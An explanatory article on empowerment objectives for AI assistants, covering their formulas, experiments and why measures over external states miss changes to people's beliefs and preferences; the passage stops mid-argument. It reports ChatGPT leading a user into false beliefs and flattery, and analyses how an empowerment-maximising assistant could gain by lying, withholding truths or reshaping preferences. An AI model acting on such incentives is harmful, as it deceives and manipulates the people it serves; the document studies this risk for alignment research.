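# How AI Systems Shape Human Beliefs and Preferences, and Why Empowerment Measures over External States Miss It

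## What is empowerment, and what does it leave out of the picture of a person?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a drive that might serve any organism or robot. Other researchers have since proposed that AI assistants should aim to increase the control of the person they work with. The usual versions count results in the outside world, such as which rooms a person can reach or which objects they can move, but not what the person believes or wants. Leaving these out matters little for a robot that moves furniture, but it may matter a great deal for a system that only produces conversation.

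Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, had used ChatGPT as a writing tool almost daily for about a year and a half when, in April 2025, it began telling her that she had lived many past lives. It said she would meet a soulmate from those lives at a beach, just before sunset, on 27 April. She told NPR that she first thought this was insane. But she was soon talking to the chatbot for ten hours a day or more, and the claims began to feel true. She scouted the meeting place in advance, then went there on 27 April and waited for the soulmate, who did not exist. CBS News' *These people turned to ChatGPT for information* and NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reported the case after she shared her chat logs with both organisations.

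In both accounts, ChatGPT only produced text. It didn't physically stop Small from doing anything, and she could have quit the conversations on any evening. Still, by the end of the month she believed things she had called crazy at the start, and had changed her plans to match. The case is clearer evidence of a change in her beliefs than in her wants. Small already believed in past lives and says she wanted a happy ending anyway, so ChatGPT may only have added a date and a place to something she already wanted. Cases this severe also seem to be rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand.

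### States, policies and Markov decision processes

Measuring control requires a description of the situation in which somebody acts. Most work on empowering assistants uses the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP contains a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule. Each state fully describes the situation at one moment, including, for example, where the person stands and which doors are open. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. An MDP usually also contains a reward, which is a number for how good a state or action is, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

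A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Someone who takes the stairs nine mornings out of ten has a policy, even if they couldn't put it into words. With an assistant present, there are two policies, and the next state depends on both parties' actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains assistants in a cooperative cooking game, writes the transition rule as P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's.

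The modeller decides what goes into the state. If the state lists only positions and obstacles, then only they can change in the model or count as outcomes.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

A person in a corridor must go through one of four doors, each leading to a different room. An observer thinks all four rooms are equally likely. Information theory measures the observer's uncertainty about which room the person will enter as the entropy H. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and four equally likely rooms have two.

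Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. In the corridor this is zero, because the door determines the room, so the mutual information is the full two bits. Now suppose the building stays the same, but the person habitually takes the first door 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The observer can guess the room fairly well before seeing the action, so H(S′) drops to about 1.36 bits, and so does the mutual information.

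Mutual information therefore mixes facts about the environment with facts about behaviour. Channel capacity separates them. Claude Shannon's theory of communication treats any link between a sender and a receiver as a channel, which a table of probabilities describes: for each signal sent, how likely is each signal received? The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the signals could achieve:

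C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The best choice for the corridor is to use all four doors equally often, which again gives two bits, regardless of the person's habits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* accounts for those habits by using the mutual information under the person's actual behavior. This quantity is called effective empowerment, and it is 1.36 bits in the example. Without a qualifier, "empowerment" means the capacity.

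### The original definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took this piece of communication theory and applied it to an agent acting in a world. The agent has an actuator, with which it acts, and a sensor, with which it perceives. Between the two lies everything else. Suppose the agent carries out n actions in a row and then reads its sensor. The sequence of actions is the signal sent, the sensor reading is the signal received, and the world is the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

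E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Here Sₙ is the sensor reading after the n-th action. The maximum runs over every way of choosing the action sequence, so the result describes the agent's situation and can't be used to predict what the agent will do. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the measure concerns an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses it. An agent with zero bits of empowerment has no influence that it can perceive, which they treat as equivalent to death.

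In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Variations on the corridor show what does and does not increase this number.

| Corridor | Rooms within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four doors to four rooms | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| A fifth door, into one of the same four rooms | 4 | 2 bits |
| Four doors, two of them into the same room | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
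| Four doors to four rooms, but each handle opens its own door 70% of the time and each other door 10% of the time | 4 | about 0.64 bits |
| Four doors to four rooms, and every handle opens a door at random | 4 | 0 bits |

A second door to the same room adds no empowerment, because Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as a single action. Unreliable doors add less than reliable ones, and in the last row the person can end up in any of four rooms but cannot control which. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) also uses doors to illustrate empowerment. In its drawing, a robot can open four doors for a person, but one is too small to pass through and two lead to the same place. If the robot opens two usable doors that lead to different places, the person has one bit of empowerment, and opening the other two does not raise it.

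Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensor registers. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), a companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed a simulated agent on an endless grid, where it could step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. They then added a box that the agent could push. If the sensor reported the box's position as well as the agent's, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now bring about different combinations of the two positions. With a sensor that reported only the agent's position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box.

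The original definition ends the channel at the agent's own sensor because an agent can't know it has control if it never perceives the effect. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who could see that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, even if you can't perceive this yourself. They also allow the receiver to be a whole series of sensor readings and, for an agent with memory, to include the memory. So the mathematics doesn't restrict empowerment to the outside world.

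Work on assistance mostly restricted outcomes to external states for convenience. Du and colleagues end the channel at the final state of the environment, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the human and robot one joint state, with no separate observations for either. Even the most generous recent version uses only states of the world. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) let the person react to what happens along the way and count the entire path of states instead of its endpoint. In a world without chance, this version of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. An external-state measure is any empowerment measure whose outcomes are states of the outside world and leave out the person's beliefs and preferences.

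### Why designers of assistants took it up

Having options is useful for many purposes, so people can value options before they know what they will use them for. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can say so without working out how their lives might go with and without it. The same goes for being healthy, rich or free. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv state the resulting rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

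Empowerment is attractive to someone building an assistant because the alternative is hard. In the standard approach, the assistant infers a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them achieve it. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward that would explain the observed behaviour. There may be too many candidate goals, or the true one may be missing from the assistant's list, in which case, as Du and colleagues observe, the assistant settles on a wrong goal and its help does harm. People also act in ways that don't serve their own goals, which misleads a system that infers goals from actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that people may not know their goals or may have changing preferences, and that optimising a wrongly specified reward can have poor consequences.

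Empowerment avoids the need to infer a person's goal. Its formula contains actions, states and probabilities but, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, no variable for a goal. An assistant can clear a blocked hallway without knowing where the person is headed. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied the idea to language models, describing a coding assistant that makes no assumptions about the person's goal and does not try to infer it.

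In this literature, changing preferences are thus a reason to choose empowerment, because an assistant that never relies on a person's wants cannot be misled when they change. This argument works as long as the assistant is not one of the causes of the change. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may well influence what they want, and the empowerment formula cannot represent that influence because it has no term for wants.

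### World, beliefs, preferences, and two kinds of influence

Discussing such influence requires names for the parts of a person that the external-state measures omit. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) provides a convenient set and later combines these parts in a joint model of how person and world change together. A woman deciding how to get to work on a winter morning will serve as an example.

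The world state, x, is the condition of her surroundings, such as whether there is ice on the road or her bicycle has a flat tyre. Her belief state, b, is what she believes about x and how confidently she believes it. She may be nearly sure that the road is icy when it is dry. Her preference state, θ, is what she wants and values. Kanwal and Tran divide θ into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and these layers can conflict. This morning she wants to stay warm, but she also has to be at her desk by nine, thinks of herself as a cyclist, and cares about the climate.

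An assistant can affect all three, and Kanwal and Tran distinguish two routes. The action, a, is the task the system carries out, such as ordering her a taxi. The interaction structure, m, is the way the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. It can ask "Shall I get you a taxi?" or "How would you like to travel?", and it can list the bicycle first or last. These choices have effects even when the facts are the same. Kanwal and Tran cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate.

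The terms a and m are separate because they have different origins. The system's learned policy determines a, while designers and institutions set m and can change it. The boundary is hard to draw in conversation because a single reply both does the task and frames it. Small blames her experience on a change to ChatGPT's memory that let it draw on all of a user's past conversations. That change was a design decision, so it belongs to m. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made one of its models too flattering, according to CBS News. A learned tendency to flatter is part of the policy that determines a. Her account isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

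Beliefs and preferences can also change separately. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might leave them believing that the site is degraded scrubland, which changes b. Or the person might keep the facts straight but, under pressure they do not notice, adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, which changes θ. In both cases they remain free to speak for or against the project. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and their judgements and actions are true to their values. They state that it can occur while the person's capacities are intact, whereas empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it concerns only capacity.

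*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which proposes human power as an objective for AI, lists "potential strategic manipulation of human beliefs" among the behaviours that its own objective might produce. Can an assistant maintain or even raise a person's empowerment over external states while changing that person's beliefs (b) and preferences (θ)? If it can, what would a measure have to include to detect the change? And since a good teacher also changes b and θ, what standard would separate harmful changes from helpful ones?

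## How do assistants that aim to empower people work?

Channel capacity is hard to compute and ignores the mistakes people make. Since 2020, researchers have designed assistants around four other proxies for a person's control. These proxies differ in what they count as an outcome and in what the assistant has to know about the person. Both differences affect whether the quantity the assistant tries to increase can reflect a change in the person's beliefs or preferences.

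### Counting the places a person could end up

Du and colleagues published the earliest of the four methods, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), in 2020. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. The reward has two parts:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E(s_h)

Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the person's. R_original covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c_emp is the weight on that estimate.

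On a small grid, the assistant can estimate E by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves, counting the different end states and taking the logarithm of that count. Counting doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost no two end states are identical. For those cases, Du and colleagues used a proxy that needs less computation. The assistant simulates a few random continuations and measures the variance of their end states, or how spread out they are.

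This proxy rewards variance in where people end up, whatever causes it. In the corridor where every handle opens a door at random, a person has zero bits of empowerment. But random tries still end in all four rooms, so the variance is the same as when the handles work. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes equal noise in every state. The proxy's advantage is that the assistant has to know which moves a person can make, but not what they want or how they choose.

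They first tested the method on a grid, against an assistant that inferred goals. A simulated person headed straight for a goal but could not shift the heavy blocks in the way, while the assistant could. The goal-inferring assistant kept a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities after each of the person's steps. These are the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid:

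| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, counted directly | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, since the person reaches the goal just as reliably in about half the steps. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then stopped beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more about where they were going. An empowerment-based assistant would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

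They also ran a study with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Each participant played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots that could override their controls. Participants landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the one whose reward included the empowerment proxy. This is good evidence that the extra term helps, but the training of both copilots also depended on the goal. They were rewarded for landing at the right site, although they couldn't observe where it was.

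It is less clear whether the participants felt more in control. They rated their control of the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked. When the researchers set c_emp too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. This is consistent with the reward, because a hovering lander can still go almost anywhere, unlike one that has landed.

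### Control under the person's actual habits

AvE scaled poorly. In the experiments of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), it matched the newer method on a grid with two blocks and learned faster, but on more crowded grids it did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The newer method is Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), and it maximises effective empowerment over time:

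E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here, π_H and π_R are the human's and the robot's policies, aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state from a random later time, with nearer times more likely. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because the formula sums over time, the assistant is also rewarded for leading the person towards situations where they will have control later. The assistant did far worse when the researchers removed this foresight and let it take whichever step was most empowering at that moment.

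The formula has a geometric interpretation. Suppose the world has only three states. Any probability distribution over them is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each action the person could take leads to one of these points, so their actions mark out a shape inside the triangle. If every action leads to the same distribution, the shape shrinks to a point and the person has no control. When the assistant moves an obstacle aside, the shape can grow, because some action now leads to a distribution that was out of reach.

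Mutual information is the average distance between the points for the individual actions and the point for the person's overall behaviour, weighted by how often the person takes each action. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* equates mutual information with the largest of these distances, but that is only correct if the person chooses actions with the frequencies that maximise mutual information. For the person who takes the first door 70% of the time, the largest distance is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, while the mutual information is 1.36 bits. The training method does not depend on the two being equal.

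Computing the sum directly would require the person's policy, which the assistant doesn't have. ESR instead trains neural networks to distinguish states that really followed a given situation from states that followed other situations. One network takes the person's action into account and another leaves it out. The difference between their scores estimates, up to a constant,

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

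The assistant's reward is how much more likely the person's action made the future that actually occurred, so the assistant has to observe what the person does.

Does more effective empowerment help people get what they want? A theorem in the same paper says that it does on average, if γ is close enough to 1:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, β describes how reliably they pick actions that serve their goal, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof starts by considering the very distant future. A single action carries information about that future only by revealing the goal that will guide all the later actions. Somebody whose actions reveal their goal isn't choosing at random, and in this model people depart from random choice only to the extent that doing so increases their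 reward. So if their actions carry a lot of information, they must be getting some reward.

The theorem assumes that every state remains reachable and that possible goals are spread evenly over all states, though people's real goals are far from evenly spread. It also assumes that the person pursues a single goal throughout, with some noise in their choices. The guarantee covers only the average, so an assistant can satisfy it while working against a particular person. The paper gives the example of a family whose decision to have a child leaves them with fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might get in their way.

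The researchers also tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A program that imitated human play took the part of the person. The scores are average rewards:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
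| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. The random assistant is the better baseline because the one that inferred rewards did about as well as random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. In one kitchen, ESR learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Following the partner's lead gives their choice more effect. None of these experiments involved real people.

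### Writing the predictable text and leaving the decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) brought the idea to language models and real users. Its assistant suggests code while a person writes a program, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion and then continues typing. Coding assistants often produce a long suggestion that begins well but then builds on a wrong assumption, which the person has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before it reaches a point where the person has a real decision to make.

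It finds those points by asking how predictable the text is. The training data consist of finished programs. The method cuts a program at a random place and has a language model, π̂, judge how likely the text after the cut was. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Language models process text as word fragments called tokens. The rule accepts a continuation as long as the combined probability of its tokens stays above 2^−η, where η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, this limit is about 80%. Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 95%, 90%, 97% and 60%. The first three have a combined probability of about 83%, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 50%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the person.

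An inequality links the rule to empowerment. The mutual information between the person's next token and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is easy to predict, typing it gives the person almost no control, and they lose little by letting the assistant do it. But high entropy doesn't guarantee that a token gives them much control. The name of a variable or the wording of a comment may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program, so the rule will leave such details to the person along with the decisions that matter.

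Empower doesn't need user ratings or a description of the task. The language model that estimated predictability did not receive the programming problem. Empower does need examples of what people write, but in this study another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote them. The training set held 4,138 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces, each with one attempted solution by Gemma.

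Gemma also played the human in the main test, on 554 problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, writing up to ten tokens per turn for up to 50 turns. Empower raised Gemma's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Empower also had the higher success rate when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the human. This makes it less likely that the assistants, which were trained on Gemma's own code, had simply learned to predict Gemma.

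In the study with real programmers, 18 participants tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. They didn't know which was which, and 14 said they would rather use Empower.

| Average | Empower | Untrained model, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
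| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rates imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model. So people took less from Empower overall, but they discarded less of each suggestion they accepted. Slightly more participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, though this could easily be chance. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. With η = 4, a continuation needed a probability of only about 6%, so this assistant wrote well past the point where the simulated one would have stopped. The study supports the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less and makes shorter suggestions, but it is weaker evidence that the theory behind the rule explains why.

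### Counting the goals a person would reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) objected to the information-theoretic measures altogether. They argue that having power means being able to attain a wide range of goals, so a measure of power should refer to goals. They developed the idea further in a theoretical paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which is the source of the formulas below.

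A goal g is a set of world states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's capability to attain g from state s is

C_g(s) = 1 if s already belongs to g; otherwise γ_h times the expected value of C_g in the next state

If the process ends without the goal, C is zero. C is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a deduction for delay. Their goal-attainment power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

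I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

If the person can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay, this measure equals log₂ k, the same as empowerment. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1 (the paper recommends 2), makes a few reliable options worth more than many unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, two certain outcomes give one bit, while four outcomes that the person can each attain half the time give log₂(4 × (½)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

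The assistant must predict how the person would act under every possible goal, but it never guesses which goal they actually have. Its model of human behaviour makes the measure differ from channel capacity. Suppose that, in the corridor with four reliable doors, the person opens the door they intended only 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Channel capacity is still two bits, but goal-attainment power, with the four rooms as goals, ζ = 2 and no discount, falls to log₂(4 × 0.7²), or about 0.97 bits. It would fall by the same amount if the person always tried the intended door but faulty handles caused the same errors.

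This leads to different behaviour when an assistant decides how many options to offer. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would always add another. Suppose instead that a person faces k options, each of which attains a different goal, and picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). As before, β describes how reliably they choose. Goal-attainment power is then highest at about

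k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has six options. The person finds the one they want about 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With twenty options, they find it only 28% of the time, and their power drops to 0.65 bits. Channel capacity meanwhile rises from 2.58 to 4.32 bits.

The result depends heavily on β. An assistant that wrongly took this person's β to be 3 would offer nineteen options and leave the person with about 0.69 bits, while calculating that this was the best choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns of this kind of wishful thinking, in which a convenient but inaccurate model of people makes an assistant's plans look better than they are.

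Mistakes also give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B, names the wrong one 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value for each step of delay. If the assistant obeys at once, the discounted chance that they get what they want is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation, the order and the confirmation are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. In the remaining 18% they disagree and the person starts again. This raises the discounted chance to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it to 0.958, because more rounds would end in disagreement and every round would take longer. So the assistant asks once and obeys if the two answers match. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because its formula doesn't account for human error.

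The model of human behaviour can also include habits, social norms and what people expect of others. In the 2025 version, the person expects the assistant to do the worst thing it hasn't promised to avoid. This gives the assistant a reason to make promises, for example by labelling its buttons, since people can plan better when they know what a button does. The assistant can also have a reason to mislead people about one another, if false expectations would help them achieve more goals.

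Evidence that such an assistant would behave as intended is still limited. Heitzig and Potham trained one on a small grid, where a locked door separated a simulated person from most of the cells. The assistant treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so the person could get through. The results on menus and confirmation are mathematical, and neither paper reports a test with real people.

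### When other people are affected

The formulas so far cover only one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (November 2025) found that helping one person can reduce a bystander's control. If an assistant moves a block out of one person's path and into another's, a measure that covers only the first person will show a gain and no loss.

Heitzig and Potham's approach includes a remedy, at least on paper. Their objective combines the power of everyone affected:

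P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

The sum runs over all people h, and ξ sets how strongly the objective protects those with little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have one bit of power each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is zero. If the assistant takes away one person's last bit to empower the other, the first person's term rises to 1, and the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. P is then negative, so the assistant has no reason to make this trade. The grid experiment included only one person, so it did not test this.

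All four methods describe the person mainly by what that person can do or is likely to do. The table shows what each method counts as an outcome and what it assumes about the person.

| Method | What it counts as an outcome | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance via Empowerment (2020) | The end states of simulated moves: how many there are, or how widely they scatter | Certain moves are open to them. Their goal and habits can remain unknown. |
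| Empowerment via Successor Representations (2024) | A later state of the environment they share with the assistant | The assistant can see their actions. The theorem also assumes one fixed goal, which they pursue with some noise. |
| Empower (2025) | The later text of the program | A language model can predict their routine typing, and they would accept text they would have written anyway. |
| Goal-attainment power (2025–2026) | Whether the world reaches the states that make up each possible goal | A model can predict how they would act for every goal, including their mistakes and what they expect of others. |

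## Why does a measure over external states miss changes inside the person?

An assistant can change where a person goes in a building without changing anything in the building itself. It can tell the person something false about the rooms, tell them something true, or change what they are looking for. Channel capacity, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power respond differently to these influences, as a small example constructed for this reference illustrates.

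### One corridor, four conversations

A person stands in the corridor with four doors, which lead to a library, a kitchen, a workshop and a music room. Every door opens, and the person knows where each one leads. They enter one room a day and want each room equally often, so they use all the doors equally. Then an assistant talks to them, and the conversation can go in four ways.

In the first version, the assistant says nothing that matters, and the person carries on as before. In the second, it falsely tells them that the workshop and the music room are locked. They believe it, never try the doors, and divide their days between the library and the kitchen. In the third, it truthfully tells them that the tools and the piano are gone. The workshop and the music room hold nothing else they want, so they also divide their days between the library and the kitchen. In the fourth, it praises the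 library day after day until they want nothing else. They still know that every door opens, but they always choose the library.

Ignoring discounting, and counting one goal per room, the three measures come out as follows, in bits:

| What the assistant does | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no influence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lies that two doors are locked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
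| Reports truthfully that two rooms hold nothing the person wants | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shifts the person's preference to one room | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Channel capacity is two bits for any corridor with four reliable doors to four rooms, and no conversation changes where the doors lead.

Effective empowerment depends on the person's actual habits. A person who is equally likely to go to any of four rooms has two bits of it, one who is equally likely to go to either of two rooms has one bit, and one who always goes to the library has zero.

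Goal-attainment power depends on whether the person would reach each of the four rooms if they wanted to. With no influence they always would, so with ζ = 2 the result is log₂(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 bits. After the lie, the person would not try the workshop door even if they wanted to be in the workshop. Their capability is 0 for that room and for the music room, which leaves log₂(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 1 bit. After the true report, the person has no reason to visit the workshop, but they would know how to get in if they had one. The same is true of the kitchen once they have come to love the library. In both cases, all four capabilities stay at 1 and the result stays at 2 bits.

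### What each measure registers

Channel capacity does not depend on how the person actually chooses, so it would still be two bits if the assistant had persuaded them never to leave the corridor. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes a related point about promises. A promise works by changing what people expect, but a robot that maximised capacity would not model human beliefs, so it would have no reason to commit itself to anything. The same argument implies that it would have no reason to avoid lying.

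Effective empowerment does fall when the person's behaviour narrows, but it falls by the same amount for the lie and the true report. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment and could foresee the effect of its words would have a reason to keep quiet about the missing piano, because the person would go on opening all four doors. It would also have a reason to unsettle people who know what they like. Someone who tried every room for a year and decided on the library without help also has zero bits, and the assistant could raise that to two by making them indifferent between the rooms again.

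Other lies leave effective empowerment unchanged. Suppose the assistant swaps the signs on the workshop and the music room. The person still uses all four doors equally, and each door still leads to one room, so effective empowerment remains at two bits. But whenever they want the workshop they end up in the music room, and vice versa, so goal-attainment power drops to one bit.

Goal-attainment power is the only one of the three that distinguishes the lie from the truth, but only if the model of human behaviour accounts for the false belief. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the person's behaviour depends on the state of the world and on their goal. The robot's earlier actions can influence that behaviour only through their effect on the state. So the state has to contain some trace of the lie, such as a record of the conversation, and the model has to predict how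 people react to such a statement. If the state includes only the person's position and the doors, it is the same before and after the lie, and goal-attainment power stays at two bits.

The size of the drop also depends on how firmly people believe what they hear. If someone who wanted the workshop would still try the handle half the time, the result is log₂(1 + 1 + ½² + ½²), or about 1.32 bits. An assistant that underestimated people's trust in it would therefore underestimate the harm its false statements do.

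Adding beliefs to the model doesn't help with the change of preference, because the sum gives every room the same weight whether or not the person wants to go there. Two bits is correct as a measure of ability, since a person who loves the library could still walk into the kitchen at any time. But it doesn't reflect that the person wanted four things a week earlier and now wants one, or that the assistant caused the change.

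To account for what a person actually wants, Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant learns which goals the person is likely to have and weights each capability by that probability. The weights add up to one, so the highest possible value in the corridor is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. After the lie, the person wants one of the supposedly locked rooms half the time and never gets there, so the value is log₂ ½ = −1 bit. This creates a new problem, because the assistant can bring the value back to zero either by admitting that the doors are open or by persuading the person to want only the library and the kitchen, and both score the same.

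### When a false belief raises the score

An assistant that maximised goal-attainment power would avoid the lie about the doors, because the lie lowers that power by a bit. But some lies increase it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* offers the hypothesis, without a formal analysis, that its robot might give people incorrect beliefs about each other's behaviour when correct ones would make them less able to attain their goals. The hypothesis concerns situations in which everyone acts sensibly given what they expect of the others, but the result is still bad for most of them.

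A fallen tree across a lane can illustrate the incentive. Moving the tree takes two neighbours, but each correctly expects the other to stay at home, so both do. If the two possible goals are a clear lane and a blocked one, each neighbour can attain only the second, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power. The assistant then falsely tells each that the other has promised to come, so each will now come out if they want the lane clear. If each is equally likely to want it clear or blocked, a neighbour who wants it clear now succeeds half the time. One who wants it blocked, perhaps to keep out traffic, can still ensure that by staying at home. Each neighbour's power therefore rises to log₂(1 + ½²), or about 0.32 bits.

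In this example, telling the truth might work just as well as lying. If an even chance of help were enough to bring each neighbour out, the assistant could tell them about that chance. Lying works better only when people need more confidence than the facts justify.

As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose subtracting from the robot's reward a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot's own model of human behaviour predicts. In the lane, each neighbour is certain that the other will come, while the model gives a probability of one half, so the penalty applies. The penalty outweighs the gain in power only if the designers weight it heavily enough. Heitzig and Potham add that it would encourage the robot to share its model with people.

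This remedy covers only a small part of the problem. It concerns beliefs about other people, so it would not change any entry in the corridor table, where the lie is about doors. It also compares beliefs with the robot's model rather than with the facts. If the model is wrong, a person's correct beliefs about their neighbours increase the penalty, which gives the robot a reason to talk them out of those beliefs. The penalty does not apply to preferences.

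Heitzig and Potham also may not want to rule out such lies entirely. They observe that the robot would manipulate beliefs only when this increased people's combined power, and they leave open whether the result is undesirable. Both neighbours in the lane gain from the lie, but they might still object if they found out, and they would have less reason to believe the assistant next time. A model that covered later conversations could count this loss of trust, as long as it predicted that people would discover the lie.

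### The defence from the long run

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a safe AI system does not need a detailed model of human values and simply needs to empower people. His main premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Whatever somebody ultimately wants, it helps to have wealth, health, knowledge and influence. For people who plan only a few days ahead, different goals require different plans. According to Cannell, these plans become more alike as the horizon lengthens, and they approach the plan that maximises power:

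plan(Σₜ γᵗ · power(wₜ)) ≈ plan(Σₜ γᵗ · value(wₜ)) as γ approaches 1

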